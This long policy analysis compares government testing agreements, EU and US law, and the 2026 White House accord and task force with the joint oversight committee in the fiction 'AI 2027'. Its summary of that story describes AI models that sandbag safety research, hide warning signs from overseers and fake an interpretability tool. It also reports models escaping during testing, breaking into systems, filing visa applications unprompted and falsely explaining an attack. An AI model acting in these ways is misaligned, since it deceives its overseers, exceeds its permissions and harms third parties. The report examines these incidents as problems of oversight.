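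No developer is publicly known to have cut off a government tester because of a critical report. The best evidence against such retaliation is that OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra even though the institute had published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1, but the reported White House request is a better explanation than resentment over the July incident.

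It is hard to find out whether testers censor themselves, because a published report doesn't show which sentences were softened. UK AISI keeps many results private and tends to publish after a launch. Security can justify both habits, since a detailed report on a jailbreak would help attackers if it came out before the developer had fixed the problem. But an institute afraid of losing access would have reason to do the same, so outsiders can't tell from UK AISI's behaviour which motive matters more.

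Not publishing makes the testers' work harder to check. When NIST and UK AISI both published results for o1 in 2024, readers could see that their scores for the same hacking test differed. Readers can't make that comparison for CAISI's work on American models in 2026. The public knows that CAISI considered Anthropic's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" only because Anthropic announced it, and no CAISI report shows which attacks the testers tried or for how long. A developer would have had no reason to announce a worse verdict.

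Outsiders have not obtained the missing information through the courts either. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the White House testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

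The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as a second set of testers. They would do the assessment, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The paper objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which would make them more independent of the companies than of the government. They would also need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, just as CAISI and UK AISI do.

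## How do the agreements compare with legal duties to test?

No law in the EU, the US or the UK yet requires developers to give government testers a new model and wait for their findings before releasing it. EU law comes closest. It requires developers to test their most capable models themselves, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. US state laws mostly require developers to publish what they have done. Proposed US federal and UK laws would go further.

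### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*) requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, attack it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks. The developer must also tell the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. But Article 55 lets the developer do its own testing and doesn't require it to show the model to a government before launch.

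These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

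The requirement for outside testing is in a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code makes exceptions for a model no riskier than one already assessed and for a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. Even with these exceptions, the code is firmer than the developers' own policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, promise external evaluations only "as appropriate".

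Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements some other way, the lawyer Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer that signs appoints the evaluator, which can be a private firm, so the code does not guarantee that a government sees the model.

### Access on demand

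According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents a developer provides don't show whether the developer has complied. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission must give reasons for demanding access, set a deadline and state the fine for refusal.

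Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of July 2026, the European Commission can ask a developer for access to a model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. None of the public terms of the British or American agreements grants powers this broad.

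A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out. A developer that ignores the request risks the same fine. Under the July regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

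These are powers to investigate, though, and a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to look at it. It is also unclear how far the powers reach before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't cover models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the view that a developer can't use the exemption for purely internal processes if its model has systemic risk. Such a model might therefore count as being on the market once the company uses it internally.

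After the incidents of summer 2026, Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. If it does not cover such models, the AI Office's powers are weakest in the weeks when CAISI and UK AISI do their pre-deployment tests.

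So far the office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The subjects included "external evaluation".

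In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has strong legal powers, but it is not publicly known to have demanded access to a model or taken one off the market, and no developer is publicly known to have resisted those powers.

### Disclosure laws in American states

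California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

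New York's RAISE Act has similar disclosure rules, which take effect in January 2027, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law gives government testers access to models. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that it used none.

Disclosure would still have helped in some disputes over voluntary access. If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch instead of three weeks later, and to say in it what role, if any, outside testers had played. But Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't establish whether a developer deserves trust, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

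Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law, including the duty to publish a framework describing its use of outside assessors. An annual audit could identify a developer that never commissions the tests it describes, but it might come months after a dangerous model went on sale.

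The table compares the voluntary agreements with the main laws and proposals.

| Arrangement | Must the developer give access? | To whom, and when? | If it refuses | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | No enforceable duty | Government testers, usually before release | No penalty under the agreement | The developer decides what to do |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on demand | The AI Office or its experts; reach before release disputed | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission can require changes, or restrict or recall the model |
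| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | Outside evaluators chosen by the developer, as part of its risk assessment | The developer must show that it complies with the Act another way | The developer must make the risk acceptable before release |
| California and New York laws | No | The public gets a report by launch | Fine for not publishing | The developer decides what to do |
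| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The US Department of Energy, before release | No release; at least $1 million a day for violations | No automatic ban |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Yes | At least one independent evaluator | Penalties tied to worldwide revenue | The government could block release |

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part. Developers would have to hand over material, including code and weights, on request. The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model after an alarming report, unless Congress later gave officials the power to stop it.

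Jay Obernolte's bill would put CAISI into law, but the centre would still need a separate power to demand access to developers' models.

Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to start again. Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Democrats will then control both houses, but a new law would still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes.

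The White House has considered making the accord that six companies signed in September legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would make internal controls, audits and board oversight compulsory, but it would not by itself give CAISI access to models.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic published a proposal for federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June 2026, two days before the export directive took the company's newest models offline. The company asks Congress to let the government "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would test their models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. They would also have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their work.

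The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would therefore apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals but not to start-ups.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. Under that plan, the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the sharp difference between the two companies' proposals. Both companies accept outside scrutiny, but OpenAI's plan, like the voluntary agreements, would leave the final decision on release to the developer.

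Dario Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development in general. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training as well as a risky release, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The British and American agreements centre on public release, so they include no such wait.

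The plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is cautious about new regulation, considers it more practical to require tests before a model helps build its successor than to ban self-improving AI. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Amodei's five headings don't answer these questions, and much of the effect of any such law would depend on the answers.

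### Britain's promised bill

Before it won the 2024 election, the British Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would turn the developers' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties. The government had still not introduced a bill by September 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for one. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, and Britain could promote them when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

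There is some logic in Burnham's putting international agreement first. Most of the developers are American, and a company facing a strict British law could launch in Britain later. Delaying would be much more expensive if several large markets had the same rule. But international agreement may take years, and any agreed principles would not necessarily include a right to test models.

### The case for staying voluntary

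Voluntary agreements are quicker to make and change than laws. The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with two developers within a year of its creation, and CAISI later rewrote both without asking Congress. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Even Amodei, who wants a law, complains that legislation "moves very slowly" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

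Legislators can avoid part of this problem by putting the duty in the law and leaving the methods to officials. The EU did this when it set the details of access by regulation. Agreements that are quick to sign also do not always produce quick access, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

Supporters of voluntary testing also argue that developers are more open with testers who can't punish them. One example is the models with weakened safeguards that NIST mentions. If testers could fine a company for what they found, its lawyers might insist on written questions and the narrowest possible answers.

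The European Commission describes informal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice", and if a developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while a separate regulator enforces the rules. A testing law could likewise require developers to give one body access and leave penalties to another.

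Voluntary candour is also limited because the developer chooses when to be candid. The candour argument is a good reason to keep testers separate from enforcers, but a much weaker reason to let a developer refuse a test.

Secret information is harder to handle. CAISI and UK AISI can draw on their countries' weapons specialists and intelligence officers, and a developer may trust its own government with material that it would not give to a foreign regulator. The AI Office has no intelligence service of its own. It could also demand the weights of an American model that the US government had forbidden the developer to export, and the developer could not obey both. The problem is easier to solve within one country, because legislators can assign testing to people who already have clearance. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the job to the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear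 weapons laboratories.

Testing may also be too immature to be the basis for deciding whether a company can sell its product, especially now that models often detect when they are being tested. A regulator with a pass mark would have to pass or fail a model despite such doubts, while an adviser can explain them alongside the results.

However, a law doesn't have to set a pass mark. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "release gate" regulation, in which a regulator decides after independent tests whether to authorise a potentially dangerous model. If the results don't satisfy the regulator, it can ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training. This works better than a pass mark when results are uncertain, but it gives officials a lot of discretion.

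### The case for compulsion

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that waits three weeks for government testers may lose customers to a rival that launches without waiting. A legal duty would remove this disadvantage by imposing the same delay on both.

Equal treatment depends on the law covering the right companies. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's, so a model can be subject to the EU's law but not California's. Belfield acknowledges that regulation based on computing power makes less sense if better methods reduce the amount a developer needs. A model could then be more dangerous than its predecessors and still fall below the threshold. A national law also has little power over a foreign company that publishes its weights from abroad, but so do voluntary agreements.

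A law could also give testers time to finish by requiring developers to wait before releasing a model. That could have let UK AISI check GPT-5.5's final safeguards before the model went on sale. EU law doesn't require this wait either, so legislators who copied the AI Act would still let developers release models before testing is finished.

Requiring clearance before release would delay every frontier model, including harmless ones and those that defenders need. If a testing body as small as CAISI had to clear them all, a queue would soon form. Legislators could set a deadline after which the developer could release the model unless the testers objected, like the 30-day wait before a drug trial in the US. This would protect developers from long delays, but an understaffed agency would let models through without examining them properly.

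A published law would also give developers a way to challenge decisions. Under the unpublished American framework, a company that thinks it has been treated unfairly has no public standard to cite. The Federation of American Scientists criticises in particular the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners. In the EU, a developer facing a fine receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond. It can see the evidence, except for some confidential material that is withheld or shown only to its outside lawyers and experts, and can challenge the final decision in court.

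These protections are weaker in an emergency, when the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. If a new American testing law left the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, officials who found the statutory process too slow could still bypass it by using those powers to send a developer another letter.

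## Do the agreements resemble a joint oversight committee?

The testing agreements do not create a joint oversight committee, a standing body on which government and company members decide together how to develop or use a frontier model. Some arrangements the White House made in autumn 2026 come closer, since officials and executives now meet and agree on deadlines. But the executives have no vote in the government's decisions, and the officials have no formal say over a model that a developer uses only in-house.

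### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a fictional story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, describes such a committee in detail. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems gradually take over its research. Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

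By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain relies on the model Agent-4 for much of its daily work, including cybersecurity. Agent-4 has aims its makers did not intend, and the safety team has begun to suspect this. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest it thinks about deception even when its task gives it no reason to. The team wants to stop using the model, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

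In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to a newspaper in October. The White House, already nervous about OpenBrain's growing power, expands an existing contract with the company to create "a joint management committee of company and government representatives". Several government employees sit on the committee alongside the company's leaders.

The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should stop all internal use of Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model nobody can trust. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give away America's lead. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests more safety training and closer monitoring so work can continue at almost full speed.

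The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The story doesn't say how many of the ten votes belong to the government, so readers can't tell whether officials could outvote the company.

The members can do little to check what they are told. OpenBrain's staff brief them, and the company's AI systems do much of the testing of its AI systems. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Its next model, Agent-5, works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that its thoughts are harmless, and the committee is delighted with the results.

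In the slower ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate earlier copies of Agent-4, ask each one the same detailed questions and catch the copies telling contradictory lies, which is enough to get the model shut down. The committee's vote gave the researchers time, but the committee could not have established that the model was lying without people who could question it directly.

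The AI Futures Project does not recommend either ending as a plan, although it prefers the one in which the committee votes to slow down. According to Axios, its 2026 proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, force developers to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. A single committee in charge of a leading company would concentrate power, so the committee in the story is more useful as a point of comparison than as a goal.

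### Six criteria

The story suggests six features to look for in a real arrangement:

1. Both the government and the company have members.
2. The members meet regularly, so they can follow up on earlier decisions.
3. They share information, including bad news about the model.
4. They have authority over development and internal use as well as release.
5. They have a rule for reaching a decision when they disagree.
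6. They answer to someone outside the committee.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the public had never heard of Agent-4 before the leak, and the danger came from the work OpenBrain gave it inside the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single large project to build human-level AI, also treats internal use as a source of risk. The project's board would approve "red lines" on the authority of AI systems that do research, and oversight would become stricter as those systems sped up the research.

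The sixth criterion comes from a weakness in the story. The White House tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established oversight, but nobody outside the committee seems able to overturn its decision. In the slower ending, the president oversees the project's leaders and later sits on the committee.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee is an example of how the criteria fit together. Its nine members meet eight times a year, vote on interest rates, publish the result and answer questions in Parliament. A Treasury official attends and may speak but can't vote. Like that official, many people in the American arrangements of 2026 have some influence without being members.

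### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted company leaders at the White House and published the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Hiscott and Hendrycks' *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) lists Musk's company as xAI, while later accounts list it as SpaceX.

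The list of companies that signed the accord differs from the list of those with CAISI testing agreements. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have not announced an agreement.

According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep the model from entering other people's systems in unintended ways.
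- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord provides for an oversight committee at each company, but its members are the company's own directors. If a model in training reaches the internet and breaks into another firm's computers, the controls should detect the break-in, the internal team should find out why the controls failed to prevent it, and the auditor should check the repair and report to the board committee. The government has no part in these steps.

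The accord goes further than the testing agreements by covering training. A developer that followed it properly would be watching a model like Agent-4 long before deciding whether to sell it. But the board would be judging a project its own company had invested heavily in, and it could accept a risk that a government official would not.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The measures are voluntary for now, but the accord allows for laws to make them compulsory later. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026) and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

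### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and another official, Scott Kupor. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists as members the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI. None of the members named in these accounts represents an AI developer.

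*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that Trump gave the Force the job of coordinating "the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide to the offices involved, notes that the June executive order gave no role to the National Security Council, the president's usual forum for security policy. During that month's disputes, Anthropic and OpenAI had to deal with the Commerce Department, two White House offices and CAISI. Developers would find it easier to negotiate with a single counterpart, and a joint committee would need one.

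But the Force does not include everyone with a stake. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, helps lead the work under the June order but was missing from public accounts of the Force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said that without CISA, the Force could struggle to work with the companies that run power grids and other essential services.

The Force had not yet formally met when it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". The directive came after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

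This is the closest any of the new bodies has come to supervising development, because the model was still in testing when it misbehaved. Officials wanted to hear about such incidents whether or not the developer planned a release. However, they would learn of the behaviour only after it happened, and mostly from the developer. Agent-4's makers could have followed the instruction in good faith and reported nothing, because they had suspicions but no incident.

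At its first official meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The announcement included a promise that the Force would "engage with frontier model developers", which is not the same as giving them seats.

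Michael's task is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton was to run a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Those at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

Cairncross left in November, and the White House chose Clayton to run his office temporarily while the nominee for the job, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). That office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and had reportedly asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. For now, Clayton leads both the Force and the office that made some of the year's most important informal requests.

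### The December deadlines

On 3 December the Force's leaders met the six companies that had signed the accord. The officials and company leaders "agreed" on deadlines for the accord's main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the dates that evening, and Stan lists them as follows.

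| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house group that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check compliance |

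The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are much less useful for judging the quality of the work. A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who takes two years to report, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The board review is only an aim, and the companies can miss any of the dates without breaking a law.

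How the dates were set may matter more than the dates themselves. In September each company had promised to supervise itself. By December, officials and executives were deciding in a joint meeting how soon that supervision should begin. If they keep meeting to review progress, they will be acting like a committee in that respect, even though nobody formally created one.

### How the arrangements compare

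The table compares the committee in the story with the real arrangements on the six criteria. "TRAINS" is the group of government specialists who help CAISI with its tests, and "trusted partners" are the organisations that the developer and the government choose to receive a powerful model early.

| Arrangement | Members from both sides | Regular meetings | Shared information | Authority over development and internal use | Rule for deciding | Answers to |
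|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee in *AI 2027* | Yes | Implied | Yes, mostly from the company | Yes | Vote | Unclear |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | No shared body | Between working teams | Yes, with each developer separately | No | The developer decides | Each side's own superiors |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Officials only | Regular contact | Among officials | No | None; it gives advice | CAISI convenes it |
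| Choice of trusted partners | Both take part | No public schedule | Yes, about the model concerned | No, only early release | None published | Not published |
| White House accord | Companies and their boards | Between companies | Within each company | Each company over its own models | Each company decides | Its own board |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials and Sacks | At least two meetings since October | Incident reports from companies | No formal power | None published | The president |

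None of the real arrangements meets all six criteria. A developer and the government are supposed to decide jointly only when choosing trusted partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also describes the wider framework as a collaboration with developers. But there is no public rule for cases where the developer wants to include a company that officials distrust. In Altman's account, the limited release of GPT-5.6 sounded more like something the government permitted than a joint choice.

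### The case for a resemblance

The frequent contact between governments and developers gives some support to the view that the agreements are an early form of joint oversight committee. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week while they worked on the company's biological safeguards. Some official committees meet less often and have less expertise in their subject. Anthropic promised in June 2026 that its staff would work alongside government testers when it provided an important new model. These relationships have lasted through several models and, in the US, a change of president.

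Only a few people see the evidence, as in the story. The government's hacking benchmark is classified and its testing framework is unpublished. If officials and executives had made a bad decision based on that evidence, outsiders would have struggled to notice.

The best argument for a resemblance is that officials and executives settled the biggest disputes of 2026 by negotiation. Anthropic got its models back after making changes and promises, and OpenAI agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6 before a public one. OpenAI's compromise also resembles the plan that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes, because in both cases the company accepts some extra precautions and continues its work.

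The story also shows how a committee could emerge without a new law. OpenBrain's contract is an "other transaction agreement", a federal contract exempt from most purchasing rules, and the White House amends it. The Defense Department used the same kind of contract with OpenAI in 2025. A government that wanted a seat on a developer's oversight committee might therefore start from a defence contract, which is enforceable, rather than from a testing agreement.

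### The case against

The testing agreements differ from a joint oversight committee because they create no joint body. CAISI sends its findings to a developer, and the developer decides what to do. A common objection to the comparison is that the agreements are one-to-one, so CAISI deals with Anthropic and OpenAI separately and no developer has a say about another's model. That is true, but a committee needs only two sides. The committee in *AI 2027* also starts with a single company, and executives from rival firms join only after the government has merged their projects with OpenBrain's.

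The testers make no decisions. In June, senior officials forced Anthropic's models offline and later let them return. If anything resembled a committee that month, its members were people such as Lutnick and Altman, and the testers were either absent or waiting to brief them.

The companies also had no vote. Lutnick did not need Anthropic's agreement to impose the export controls, and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The developers keep their own powers, above all the power to decide what to build. Committee members who lose a vote have to accept the result, as the worried researchers' allies do when they lose by two votes. No developer has agreed to be bound in this way, nor has the government, so each side can still refuse and fall back on its own powers, as in a negotiation.

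American law gives the White House a reason to invite executives to meetings rather than make them members. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group with outside members that advises the executive branch generally needs a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings, although it can close meetings to protect secrets. Groups made up entirely of federal employees are exempt. Rivals that agreed among themselves to hold back their models might also face a charge of collusion under competition law. The FTC enforces that law, so Ferguson's place on the Force may reassure the companies, but it does not exempt them.

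The most serious difference concerns models that stay inside the company. The testing agreements and the June executive order centre on public release. A developer that used a model like Agent-4 for research and did not plan to sell it could keep it from CAISI and UK AISI indefinitely without breaking its commitment to pre-deployment testing. The accord calls for companies to monitor such a model themselves, and the Force wants to hear if it does something alarming. Neither gives officials a say in whether the company keeps using the model, which was the only question before the committee in the story.

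On balance, the case against a resemblance is stronger. The agreements resembled a joint oversight committee only in how officials and executives behaved during a few tense weeks. They could stop behaving that way at any time, whereas a standing committee would have to meet even when nothing had gone wrong.

### Committee or technical staff?

CAISI and UK AISI may supply evidence to a joint committee if one emerges, but they are unlikely to be the committee. The Bank of England divides work this way, with staff economists preparing forecasts and committee members voting. The testers' skills suit supplying evidence, and the events of 2026 show that politicians want to keep the large decisions for themselves.

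Advising such a committee would be an important role for outside testers. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's committee goes wrong partly because it has no experts of its own, and in the better ending the breakthrough comes from outsiders who question Agent-4 directly. UK AISI did something similar on a smaller scale when it replayed the July incident. A committee that heard only Mythos 5's first explanation, that the people it attacked were part of the exercise, might have accepted it.

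CAISI seems to be moving towards such a role, though in a disorderly way. Its officials have reportedly been asked to answer to the White House cyber office, which Clayton is due to run, and there was a plan to move three of its senior people to the White House. If both changes last, the centre's findings could reach the chair of the Force without going through the Commerce Department.

There are also reasons to doubt it. For its first report on AI risk, the Force turned to the president's science council, most of whose members come from outside government, although the report covers subjects that CAISI tests. Under the accord, auditors hired by each company check that company's controls. If the Force relied on their reports, its members would depend on evidence that the developers had paid for, an arrangement uncomfortably close to OpenBrain's committee. CAISI might then play little part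 in either the evidence or the decision.

Even if testers had a secure place as a joint committee's technical staff, they would answer partly to executives of the companies they were testing, who might prefer softer or slower reports. Letting the testers publish their main findings or also report to Congress would reduce this risk, as would a second opinion from abroad. UK AISI could provide one, but it would need early access, and in September the White House reportedly wanted it to wait. *AI 2027* describes a more extreme case, in which America's allies discover that they have been shown only obsolete models.

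### What to watch for

Several developments would suggest a real committee. A developer might give company and government representatives formal seats on one body, with a published charter and a tie-breaking rule. The government might add a management committee to a defence contract, as it does in the story. Or a developer might argue for continuing to use a model, lose the vote and switch the model off. Another cordial meeting that produces a list of deadlines would be much weaker evidence, because every company can agree to a deadline that requires little of it.

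Two changes would show that the testers had become a committee's staff. CAISI would get access to models at set points during training, including models with no release date. Officials would have to wait for its assessment before making a decision, and record their reasons if they disagreed with it. More money for CAISI would help, but a larger centre could keep advising developers much as it does now.

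The first evidence may come early in 2027. By the end of January, the companies should have set internal standards and may have held their first board reviews. If they also send the auditors' findings to the Force, officials will have a regular source of information about models still in development. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February. It could disband after delivering its report, continue as a group of officials, or ask the companies to join a permanent body. Only the last option would make it closely resemble the committee in *AI 2027*.
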